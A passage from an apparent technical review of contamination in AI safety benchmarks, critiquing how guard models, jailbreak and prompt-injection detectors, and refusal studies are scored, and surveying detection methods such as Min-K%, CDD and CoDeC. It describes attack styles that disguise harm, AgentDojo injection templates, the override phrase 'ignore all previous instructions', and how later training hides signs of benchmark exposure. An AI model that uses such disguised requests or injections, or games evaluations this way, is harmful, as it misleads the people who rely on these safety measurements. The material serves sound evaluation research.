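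If a from-scratch detector tested with LODO on the same datasets also did much better on AdvBench than on HarmBench, exposure would not be needed to explain the difference. A public score therefore needs both LODO, to test whether the detector can handle a new source, and a clean baseline with fresh items, to estimate how much the backbone's exposure contributed.

### Gate AI's leakage checks

Goehausen and Sousa run several checks of this kind on Gate, a detector that their company sells. They combine 16 public datasets, with 12,111 prompts in all, and divide the prompts at random into five folds. They test on each fold using a version of Gate trained on the other four. Gate's main result, an F1 of 97.4% with 1% false alarms, comes from these random folds.

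A second run keeps near-duplicates in the same fold, so that the detector never trains on a close copy of a test prompt. Two prompts count as near-duplicates if at least about 80% of the five-character sequences found in either prompt occur in both. F1 on ordinary folds minus F1 on these grouped folds estimates how much the copies helped. This is a sensible measure, but Goehausen and Sousa don't report its value, and they acknowledge that it would miss translations and loose paraphrases.

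Grouped folds still leave other prompts from the same dataset in training, so they don't remove the advantage of training on its style. This makes Gate's ranking hard to interpret. Gate ranks first on 8 datasets, but the version tested had trained on other prompts from each of them, while some competitors may never have trained on the dataset being scored. Goehausen and Sousa also run LODO, where the score on the role-playing prompts of one dataset, ILION-Bench, is much lower than average. The LODO scores would be a fairer basis for the ranking.

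Their shuffled-label check is much weaker. They shuffle the correct answers and rescore Gate's existing predictions against them. The result should be close to chance, and they take this as evidence that Gate isn't exploiting leaked information. But any set of predictions would score at chance against random answers, including those of a detector that had memorised the whole test. Their software supports retraining on shuffled labels, which would be a better check for faults in the training procedure, but they don't report a result.

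The F1 reported after shuffling, 84.44%, is also odd because it equals the score for flagging every prompt. Gate's precision and recall at its default threshold imply that it flags about 73% of prompts, which should give an F1 of about 73% against shuffled answers. The reported F1 therefore can't come from Gate's decisions at that threshold.

None of these checks could detect pretraining exposure, because none changes what the backbone learned before Gate's own training. Goehausen and Sousa consider such exposure almost certain. They propose testing Gate on attacks written after its underlying models' training ended, and comparing its score on each dataset with how often that dataset appears in indexed web corpora. The first is the better test, because widely copied datasets may also be easier or more common in fine-tuning data. Running a from-scratch detector on the same 16 datasets would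 help correct the comparison for difficulty.

### The benchmark that Baszta's developers dropped

Górski and colleagues found a more direct leak by searching their training data for the exact text of each benchmark. Of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, 899 were in the training set, because the team had added the benchmark's test file as an ordinary data source. Their classifier separated PL-Guard's safe and unsafe texts with an F1 of 0.997, a result they attributed to memorisation and excluded. On another Polish benchmark with no matching items, the classifier's F1 was 0.562, although that benchmark also has noisier labels and different categories.

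A robustness test had not revealed the problem. The classifier did no worse on PL-Guard's adversarial version than on the original, which would normally suggest robustness, but 765 of the 900 adversarial items were also in the training set. A model trained from scratch on the same data would have had the same leak.

The team could use LODO to make the benchmark usable again by retraining without the two PL-Guard files and any copies, then testing on PL-Guard. They could not do the same for the other companies' guard models in their comparison, because they had no way to search those models' training data.

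## Newly written prompts as the control: two tests of public benchmark scores

Researchers can test a detector on newly written prompts even when its developer keeps the training data secret. Young (2025) tested ten published detectors this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. In *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, Wedd (2026) reports an 83-point gap between public and new prompts in how often a language model complies with harmful requests. In both studies, the new prompts differ from the public ones in much more than their age, so neither figure measures inflation.

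### Ten detectors and 145 new prompts

Young's public prompts come from JBB-Behaviors, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Most of the 145 new prompts give a respectable reason for a questionable request, such as academic research or a company's security test. Others appeal to sympathy or tell the model to ignore its instructions.

The two sets have very different shares of benign prompts. The sources that Young lists add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445. The error analysis mostly resolves this discrepancy. It lists 800 harmful public prompts and 510 benign prompts in total, 10 of them new. The public set therefore had 500 benign and 800 harmful prompts, and the new set had 10 benign and 135 harmful prompts.

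A detector that never flags anything would score 38.5% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. That is a gap of nearly 32 points for a detector that does exactly the same thing on both. In general, if a detector passes a share B of benign prompts and catches a share H of harmful ones, and these rates don't change between the sets, its accuracy will still fall by

(500/1,300 − 10/145) × (B − H) = 0.316 × (B − H)

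LlamaGuard-3-8B passes 97.3% of benign prompts and catches 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates it would score 50.8% on the public set and 27.0% on the new one. Young observed 51.1% and 24.8%. The table shows the same calculation for the nine detectors for which Young reports a gap.

| Detector | Public | New | Gap in points | Expected from class mix | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
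| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3.4 | 34.5 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 15.6 | 23.0 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14.2 | 26.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 | 54.3 |

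The class mix explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap and most of ShieldGemma-9B's, but almost none of Qwen3Guard's. Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points, so any unexplained gap smaller than that could be due to chance.

Qwen3Guard also caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set than in the public set. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Up to 10 of those 49 could have been benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29% to 36%. Its overall detection rate implies that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. By the same calculation, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 46% to 53% of the harmful new prompts and about 50% of the harmful public ones, so it showed no measurable drop.

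Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices against new attacks because their gaps are small. They scored highest on the new set, but each also failed on more than a third of benign prompts, which barely lowered their scores because 93% of the test prompts were harmful. Some of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's errors were responses that gave no verdict. Young reports that it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, which implies that more than a third of its answers to harmful prompts contained no readable classification. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. A detector that often fails to give a verdict on both sets can have a small gap without generalising well.

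### Exposure or harder prompts

Young suggests in the abstract that contamination caused the gap, but acknowledges in the limitations section that nobody can prove this from these data. Young adds that a different kind of prompt, overfitting to a style, or real differences in ability could produce the same gap.

The results on the public prompts are evidence that difficulty matters a great deal. The detectors' average error rate ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across the categories of JBB-Behaviors, but was 54.8% and 56.9% on the two jailbreak collections. One of those collections dates from 2022 and 2023, before JBB-Behaviors, so its prompts were harder despite having been public for longer.

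The results on the 28 new prompts with a business framing support the same conclusion. The nine detectors got 96.8% of these classifications wrong, or all but 8 of 252. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 7 of the prompts, so the other eight detectors together got only 1 of 224 classifications right. It would be surprising if memorisation of public benchmarks had made detectors from several companies fail so similarly. Their criteria for harm probably don't cover such prompts.

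In some cases they may be right. One published example is a question about how a company would notice gradual deterioration in its machinery. Another, from the borderline category, is about which household chemicals people should never mix. The error rates imply that Young labelled at least nine of the ten borderline prompts harmful. The annotators agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they could all have applied the same broad definition of harm, in which case a detector with a narrower definition would lose points.

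Difficulty that affects all detectors equally can't explain why Qwen3Guard beat Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B by 6 points on the public set but lost to it by 13 on the new one. The two pass similar shares of benign prompts. With 145 prompts, the 95% interval on the 13-point deficit is about plus or minus 11 points, so the reversal is probably real. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3Guard on some of the public collections, or on many prompts like them. It may also define harmful requests differently from IBM, which makes Granite Guardian. New prompts that are harmful by anyone's definition would help to distinguish between these explanations.

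### A language model's own refusals

Wedd's study is about whether a language model answers or refuses a harmful request, with no separate detector. Exposure here could mean that the developer trained the model to refuse the benchmark's prompts.

For the public set, Wedd took the first 60 requests in AdvBench. The new set has 60 scenarios involving robots and other machines, which Wedd wrote in March 2026 and kept in a private repository. These scenarios hide the harm by dividing it into harmless-looking steps, by describing it in neutral technical language, or by putting the model under pressure. The table shows how many prompts each model complied with.

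| Model | AdvBench | New scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 59 (15.3%) | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 83 points |
| Trinity Large Preview | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 52 of 59 (88.1%) | 51 points |
| Nemotron-3-nano-30B | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 33 points |

Wedd uses Nvidia's Nemotron model as the reference. Nemotron's 33-point gap supposedly measures how much harder the new scenarios are to refuse, and the other 50 points of Qwen3-8B's gap would then be a sign of contamination. This is the difference-of-drops formula with Nemotron in place of the clean baseline. The 95% interval for the 50-point difference is wide, at about 27 to 73 points, but chance alone is not a plausible explanation.

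Nemotron isn't a clean control. It is an ordinary pretrained model, newer than AdvBench, and its developer may also have trained it to refuse AdvBench's requests. Subtracting its gap would then hide some of Qwen3-8B's. Even two unexposed models need not have equal gaps if their developers gave them different safety training. With Trinity as the reference, the estimate falls from 50 points to 32. Elsewhere in the same preprint, Trinity's compliance with the new scenarios is 56.7% instead of 88.1%, which would raise the estimate to 63.

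Nemotron's gap also depends heavily on which new prompts the model receives. An earlier report on the same question from Failure-First, Wedd's research project, tested Nemotron on a different set of 15 new prompts. Nemotron complied with none of them, which made its gap minus 43 points. The set is small, but the 95% interval for 0 out of 15 reaches only about 20%, well below Nemotron's 43.3% on AdvBench. Because this reference model's gap can change sign with the choice of new prompts, the gap doesn't measure a general effect of novelty.

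A more basic problem is that the two sets of prompts differ in domain and style. AdvBench's requests are short and state the harm openly, while the new scenarios are longer, concern physical machines and disguise the harm. A model trained to refuse thousands of blunt requests, none of them from AdvBench, could easily refuse AdvBench's requests and comply with the new scenarios. Wedd acknowledges this but argues that a genuinely safe model would refuse to cause physical injury in any setting. Even if that is true, the gap shows only that Qwen3-8B's safety training was narrow and is not evidence of memorisation.

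Wedd's project has drawn different conclusions from this comparison. The earlier Failure-First report, which had results on both sets only for Trinity, calls the question of overfitting "inconclusive" and instead describes a gap in the sophistication of the attacks. A Failure-First summary of the Qwen3-8B results suggests overfitting specific to Qwen3, and the preprint calls training on AdvBench the simplest explanation. The Qwen3-8B results are more dramatic than Trinity's, but they come from the same two sets of prompts and have the same confounds.

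### What keyword grading does to the gap

Wedd graded the responses with a program that looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and signs of compliance such as numbered steps. Keyword matching is a common way to score AdvBench. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing how fine-tuning affects safety, describes a version with a fixed list of refusal phrases.

Keyword grading measures the style of a response more than its content. For example, a model that declines politely and then lists safe alternatives in numbered steps may count as having complied. An empty response can count as compliance too, because it contains no refusal phrase. When Wedd tested the much larger Qwen3.5 on 28 scenarios, 11 of the responses were empty. Counting them as refusals lowered the model's compliance rate from 46.4% to 7.1%.

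Wedd argues that such errors cancel out when the same program grades the same model on two sets. They cancel only if the program makes errors at the same rate on both, and the project's own data suggest that it doesn't. Failure-First compared keyword verdicts with those of language models on 4,875 responses. The language models did not confirm 67.3% of the keyword compliance verdicts, and this share ranged from 49.1% to 88.9% across attack families. The 67.3% figure somewhat overstates the error rate because it includes 585 responses for which the language models returned an error or no usable grade. Some of these language models were also very small and make mistakes of their own.

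Grading errors would shrink the gap even if the error rate were the same on both sets. If only 32.7% of the compliance verdicts were correct on each set, Qwen3-8B's real compliance would be about 5% on AdvBench and 32% on the new scenarios, a gap of 27 points instead of 83. This calculation shows how much the gap depends on the grading, but it isn't an estimate for Wedd's data, since nobody has reported a regrade of those responses.

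Grading errors can also go in opposite directions for different models, so subtracting one model's gap from another's could add the errors together. In another experiment, Failure-First found that regrading lowered the measured success of attacks on OpenAI's Codex from 84% to 42% but raised it from 4% to 30% for Anthropic's Claude. Regrading has already overturned one of the project's findings. Keyword grading of 120 responses had suggested that safety instructions did nothing for permissive models, but grading the same responses with a language model showed that a one-line instruction cut successful attacks from 33% to 7%.

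Qwen3-8B's AdvBench results also differ between the project's documents. It complied with 9 of 59 requests in the preprint and 2 of 60 in the earlier report. That difference is small next to the 83-point gap, but it shows that the compliance rate depends on more than the model.

### What a from-scratch detector would add

Neither Young nor Wedd measures how much harder the new prompts are than the public ones for a system that hasn't seen either set. A detector trained from scratch could provide that measure. For Young's study, a researcher would train the detector on listed data that excludes every public collection in the test, whereas LODO excludes one collection at a time.

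Suppose the from-scratch detector catches 80% of the harmful public prompts and 25% of the harmful new ones, with the same false alarm rate on each set. A drop like Qwen3Guard's could then be explained without exposure. If the detector instead caught 60% of both, the new prompts would not be harder in any way it can detect, and exposure or overfitting would become a much better explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop. This comparison depends on the false alarm rate, and 10 new benign prompts are far too few to measure it. With one false alarm in 10, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%.

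The detector would be less informative for Wedd's study. Labelling a prompt as harmful and refusing to answer it are different tasks, so the researcher can't simply subtract the detector's drop from Qwen3-8B's. The detector could still show whether AdvBench's requests are easy to recognise from their wording alone and the new scenarios are not. The researcher would also need to run it on harmless robot scenarios, to check that it isn't passing or flagging everything that mentions a robot.

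A word-counting model can't recognize a dangerous plan whose individual steps are harmless. The new scenarios might therefore be much harder for it than for a language model. If the new items matched the public ones more closely, the baseline would have a smaller difference in difficulty to correct for.

### Writing fresh items that match the public ones

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) is the best-known example of matching. It introduced GSM1k, a new math test that imitates the public GSM8K. The two tests were matched on the share of problems that people solve, the number of steps in the solution and the size of the answer. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word also tended to have larger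 drops, which is separate evidence of exposure to those problems.

GSM1k could still be harder in some way that nobody matched. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes looking for contamination in a model's internal states, suggests first training a simple classifier to tell old items from new ones by surface features. If the classifier does no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy near 0.5, the sets match on those features. Wedd's two sets would almost certainly fail this check, since a single feature such as the mention of a machine would separate most of the prompts.

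To match AdvBench, the new prompts should be short, direct requests that cover the same range of topics but differ in content. The Failure-First report recommends this as the next experiment. Writers should follow the original procedure as closely as possible, as Recht and colleagues did for photographs. Researchers who use a language model to write the prompts, as Zou and colleagues did, should search the output for near copies of the original requests.

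Annotators should label old and new prompts in one shuffled list, without knowing which are which. This would have shown whether Young's new prompts are more ambiguous than the public ones. Both sets should also have the same share of benign prompts, preferably with a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, as in JBB-Behaviors.

Choosing new prompts because current models fail on them produces a gap by itself, so researchers should also avoid doing this. For example, Wedd tested Qwen3.5 on 28 scenarios that another model had complied with every time. Young likewise acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

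The gaps can be smaller when the two sets of prompts are more similar. The safety benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) replaced the prompts of AIR-BENCH 2024 with newly generated ones, mostly in the same risk categories, and used the same language model to grade both versions. On a scale from 0 (the model always complies) to 1 (it always refuses), the changes in score for 14 models ranged from +0.03 to −0.20 and averaged −0.06.

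These changes also reflect differences between the two sets of prompts, so they don't measure inflation alone. The new prompts are deliberately more realistic, half of them begin with an appeal to authority, and 21 of the 335 categories are new. Llama 3 8B dropped by 0.09 even though Meta released it in April 2024, about three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 came out, so a score can fall that much without exposure to the benchmark. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20, but only the part of that drop beyond what an unexposed model would lose could be inflation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so their scores aren't evidence of what the models had learned.

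### Dated items

A researcher can sort existing prompts by date instead of writing new ones, and compare a detector's results on prompts from before and after its training ended. But attacks change over time, and this alone can make the later results worse. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A from-scratch detector with the same cut-off date would help, because the same drift would affect it, but it would have had no exposure in pretraining.

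The opposite error is also possible. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found it with questions based on scientific papers. When a language model wrote multi-step problems from the papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on papers published after their training data ended. When the models instead filled in blanks in the papers' abstracts, most results showed a drop after that date, of between 3.5 and 5.3 points for three models.

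Zhang and colleagues then took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, a model with published training data, and estimated which documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones, so rewriting the material largely removed the measured link between the answers and their source. The absence of a drop in scores on newer items is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, especially if the older items had been reworded.

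### Withholding part of a benchmark from the start

Benchmark developers can avoid most of the matching problem by keeping a random part of the items private while publishing the rest. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, suggests a private split as a remedy for contamination. If the split is random, the two parts have the same expected difficulty, style and class mix, so no second detector is needed to correct for difficulty. An unexposed detector should score the same on both parts, apart from chance.

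This method also needs fewer items. If a detector would score 90% without exposure and scores 95% on the public part, about 430 items in each part give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The four-score design needs about 1,600 public and 1,600 fresh items for the same chance. The method still misses any benefit that carries over from the public items to the private ones, which Opoku and Banahene found can be most of the effect. It can no longer be used for AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors, because their developers published all their prompts.

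## Testing a guard or judge for memorised items: PromptArmor and the detection methods

AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors have no private half to compare with, so a researcher who suspects that a model has seen them may have to test it for traces of the items. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model they used as a prompt-injection detector. It could rarely complete texts from the benchmark, so they concluded that it probably hadn't memorised them. But a detector could have learned to recognise an attack from a text that it can't recite.

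### PromptArmor's memorisation test

PromptArmor screens the material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a list of bank transactions. It asks a general language model to look for an injection in the material and copy it out. A short program then deletes the copied passage. The method involves no training on labelled attacks.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 in which an agent carries out ordinary tasks using data that contains an attacker's instructions. The benchmark has 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table gives results for several language models used in PromptArmor and for two fine-tuned detectors.

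| Detector | Injections missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.13% | 0.56% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.23% | 0.07% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 15.74% | 11.24% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa detector | 22.03% | 28.41% |
| DataSentinel | 48.78% | 0.10% |

GPT-4.1 is newer than AgentDojo, so its training data could include the benchmark. PromptArmor looked for signs of this by cutting each AgentDojo text at a random point, giving GPT-4.1 the beginning and comparing its continuation with the real ending. It measured similarity with a variant of edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and treated a text as memorised if its similarity was above 0.6. The average similarity was 0.34, and 3.5% of the texts exceeded 0.6.

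These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Emails and transaction lists contain many stock phrases, and GPT-4.1 might complete 3.5% of them well without having seen any. The team could have written new emails and transactions in the same format and run the same test on them. They could also have tested a text that GPT-4.1 certainly knows, such as a famous speech, because a model trained to answer questions may not continue a text even when it is able to.

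Even taken at face value, 3.5% is too little to explain PromptArmor's lead. If GPT-4.1 had memorised all those texts and would otherwise have misjudged every one, its error rates without memorisation would still be only about 4%, far below those of Protect AI's detector.

### Exposure that the test would miss

AgentDojo's attacks use four templates, one of which presents the attacker's instruction as an important message. A model that recognises the templates can find every attack, and it could have learned them from a paper or blog post about AgentDojo without being trained on any of the benchmark's emails. The completion test would probably not reveal this.

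In a more informative experiment, the team used AgentVigil, a program that writes and refines attack templates, and kept the five templates that worked best against undefended agents. PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 missed 4.86% of the new attacks, 4.7 percentage points more than with the published templates. Some of this increase is probably because the new attacks were harder, since they succeeded against undefended agents 70.48% of the time, compared with 54.53% for the published ones. Knowing the published templates therefore probably didn't help by much more than a few points. Both tests used emails and attacker goals from AgentDojo, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4.1 benefited from having seen those.

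Shi and colleagues also argue that PromptArmor remains effective with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released before AgentDojo existed. GPT-3.5 made fewer errors than Protect AI's detector, so a model can beat that detector without exposure to the benchmark. But its error rates were far higher than GPT-4.1's, and the difference could come from exposure as well as ability. GPT-3.5 also did not recognise the term "prompt injection", and it missed 60.24% of the attacks until the team added a definition written by the newer GPT-4.1.

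GPT-4o may be a better control. OpenAI released its first version in May 2024, a month before AgentDojo appeared, and GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4.1. If the team used that first version, the result shows that a model can score near-perfectly on AgentDojo without having been exposed to it. But OpenAI later released updates under the same name, and the paper doesn't specify which version the team used.

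### How the main methods work

Completing a text is only one possible sign of exposure. Methods that look for other signs differ most in how much access they need to the model or its training data.

N-gram overlap needs the training corpus but not the model. The researcher lists every run of n consecutive words in a test item and searches the corpus for each one. OpenAI used runs of 13 words to check GPT-3's training data. The method is hard to apply to safety prompts because many harmful requests have fewer than 13 words, and shorter runs such as "ignore all previous instructions" appear in many texts unrelated to any benchmark. The search also misses paraphrases.

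Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The researcher needs the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or word fragment), given the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens))

Training on a text makes it more predictable, so low perplexity is a sign of exposure. But simple or formulaic text has low perplexity even for a model that has never seen it.

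Min-K% tries to reduce this problem by using only the least predictable tokens. If E is the set of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |E| is their number, then

Min-K% score = (1/|E|) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens), summed over the tokens in E

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and a model that hasn't seen it gives them the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02. With k = 20, E contains the last two, and the score is (ln 0.05 + ln 0.02)/2 = −3.45. If training on the prompt raised those two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the score would rise to −1.06 and perplexity would fall from 2.5 to 1.6. The idea is that a model can guess most of an ordinary sentence but is unlikely to predict an odd name or number unless it has seen the text.

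Oren and colleagues' order test applies to a whole dataset. If the order of the items is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. The researcher adds up the token log-probabilities for the published order and for many shuffled versions. If the published order scores higher than all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The test controls false alarms without assumptions about the style of the text, but it can't detect items that appeared in the training data individually, paraphrased or in a different order. Safety benchmarks often group their items by type of harm, which makes the published order easier to predict even for an unexposed model, so the researcher should then shuffle only within each group.

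CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, needs only the model's answers. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, describes the procedure. The researcher asks the model the same question 51 times, once with the randomness turned off and 50 times with it on. The score is the share of the 50 random answers that are nearly identical to the fixed one:

peakedness = (1/50) × (number of random answers within 0.05 × L token edits of the fixed answer)

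L is the length of the longest answer after each is cut to 100 tokens, so a random answer can usually differ by at most five tokens and still count as a close match. The reasoning is that a model will keep repeating an answer it has memorised. The original version of CDD flags a question if the score exceeds 0.01, so one close match in 50 is enough.

CoDeC measures how examples from a dataset affect the model's predictions on other items from the same dataset. It comes from Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. For each item x, the researcher records the average log-probability of its tokens twice, once with x alone and once with another item from the dataset in front of it:

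Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. An example usually helps a model with an unfamiliar dataset, because it shows the format and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset has already learned both, and the example may interfere with what it has memorised.

### Results when the training data are known

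Sela tested several detection methods on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using 100 leaked and 100 clean questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The leaked questions appeared 1, 5 or 10 times in the fine-tuning data, and the models were trained for 3 or 20 passes over that data. The table shows the share of questions that each method classified correctly for the largest model after 3 passes. Guessing would give 50%.

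| Fine-tuning method | Copies of each leaked question | CDD | Perplexity | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapters (rank 8) | 1 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| Small adapters (rank 8) | 10 | 51% | 78% | 77% |
| Large adapters (rank 256) | 1 | 50% | 75% | 74% |
| Large adapters (rank 256) | 10 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With small adapters, even ten copies and three passes didn't make the model repeat itself, so CDD found nothing, but perplexity still identified most of the leaked questions. This is good evidence that training on a text can leave a measurable trace in a model that doesn't recite it, and the main reason to be cautious about PromptArmor's completion test.

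The weakest positive results are less convincing. Sela used the best possible threshold for each method, apparently chosen on the same questions. With 100 questions of each kind, a method with no real signal would average about 54% this way and score at least 59% about one time in twenty, so the 58% for perplexity could be chance. The leaks were also unusually easy to find, because the model was trained on them repeatedly at the very end of its training. Most exposure in pretraining comes much earlier and makes up a far smaller share of the data.

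Light exposure is much harder to detect. *Excess Separability* discusses a classifier that uses a model's internal activations to distinguish seen items from unseen ones. On models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, its AUROC was 0.540 for items that appeared once and 0.519 for items that appeared twice, both near chance. The paper's own protocol also found no contamination in the deliberately contaminated models it tested. One result initially appeared significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 when the calculation included the uncertainty in the baseline.

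CoDeC's published results look much better. Zawalski and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.999 for separating datasets that models had trained on from those they had not, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%. However, the seen datasets were parts of large training corpora, while the unseen ones included newer benchmarks and news, so the two groups differ in style as well as in exposure.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran a harder comparison, using training and held-out texts from the same sources. They tested CoDeC on four parts of the Pile, the public corpus behind Pythia, with four sizes of model. It flagged all 16 training sets and all 16 held-out sets, so it was right half the time. Zawalski and colleagues themselves warn that a high score doesn't prove the model was trained on the dataset, and found that fine-tuning on some of a benchmark's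 questions also raises the score on the others. A language model trained on many blunt harmful requests could therefore get a high CoDeC score on AdvBench without being trained on it.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested two forms of dataset inference, which combines weak signals from many texts. LLM Dataset Inference calculates several scores for each text, including perplexity, and tests whether the suspect dataset shows stronger signs of having been in the model's training data than a similar dataset that was not. When no such dataset exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write one.

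With well-matched texts from the Pile, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. It did much worse on OLMo 2, which was trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, two other public tests. It flagged all three sets of training questions in every size of OLMo 2, probably because the training and test questions in MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty or style. Overall, it was right in 12 of 18 cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 13 and CoDeC in 9, while always answering "not trained on this" would have been right in 15.

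Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a different weakness. When its language model was trained on 2,000 texts from each source, the imitations it wrote were so poor that a classifier could tell most of them from real text without using the audited model. The method was right in 12 of 32 cases on the Pile, and in 23 of 32 with a generator trained on far more text. Across 25 models and all three methods, Zarzecki and colleagues found that 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

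### Reinforcement learning can hide the signs

Later training can remove the signs that a model has seen benchmark questions without removing the gain in its score. In its main experiment, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions, with or without half the questions from six benchmarks. Including those questions raised the average score by 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%. In the related experiment described earlier, which used three copies of the benchmarks, the gain was 10.8 points.

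The contaminated model then underwent brief reinforcement learning on clean questions, generating several answers to each and learning from the better ones. After this training, the AUROC for separating seen from unseen questions fell from 0.755 to 0.613 for simple loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and from 0.750 to 0.613 for Min-K%. CDD had been close to chance from the start.

Most of the benefit remained. The paper puts the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but this compares the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model given the same reinforcement learning scored 40.5%, against 45.6% for the contaminated one, so the like-for-like inflation is about 5 points.

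The main cause was clipping, a common safeguard that stops a single training step from changing the model too much. Reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC of the loss method by 14.2 points with clipping and by 2.2 points without it. Further ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the questions.

Exposure at the end of training can be just as hard to detect. The study fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that already reasoned step by step, on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Its average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but none of the ten detection methods exceeded an AUROC of 0.63. The model's confidence had risen about as much on unseen questions as on seen ones. These experiments used mathematics and science questions, but general models that serve as detectors or evaluators often go through similar training.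 A clean result from perplexity or Min-K% is therefore weak evidence that they have not seen the test items.

### How many items an audit needs

An audit may also miss exposure because the benchmark is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level:

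smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items and e is the strength of the signal. e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores.

JBB-Behaviors has 200 requests. With a signal of 0.5, the smallest detectable share of memorised requests is 2.486 / (0.5 × 14.1), or 35%. This assumes that the researcher knows exactly how unseen requests score. If the researcher has to estimate that from another 200 requests, the smallest detectable share rises to 50%. An audit could easily miss the 18 requests (9%) that JBB-Behaviors took from AdvBench, even if a model had trained on all of them.

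The activation classifier's AUROC of 0.54 on items seen once corresponds to a signal of only about 0.14 if the scores follow normal curves with equal spread. The formula then gives a share of more than 100%, so an audit of 200 requests would probably find nothing even if the model had seen all of them.

The formula is only a guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes for nine combinations of model and score, it missed its target in all nine. They recommend simulating the actual test instead. They also require a check like the one described earlier for old and new prompts, in which a classifier tries to tell the seen and unseen texts apart without using the model. Six of their comparisons failed this check because the two sets came from different corpora.

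Small benchmarks are a problem for dataset inference too. Zarzecki and colleagues' standard set-up uses 250 texts from each side to train its classifier and at least 1,000 for the final test, but XSTest has only 450 prompts and the deepset collection has 662. BIPIA has enough prompts, but they are far from independent because it repeats instructions.
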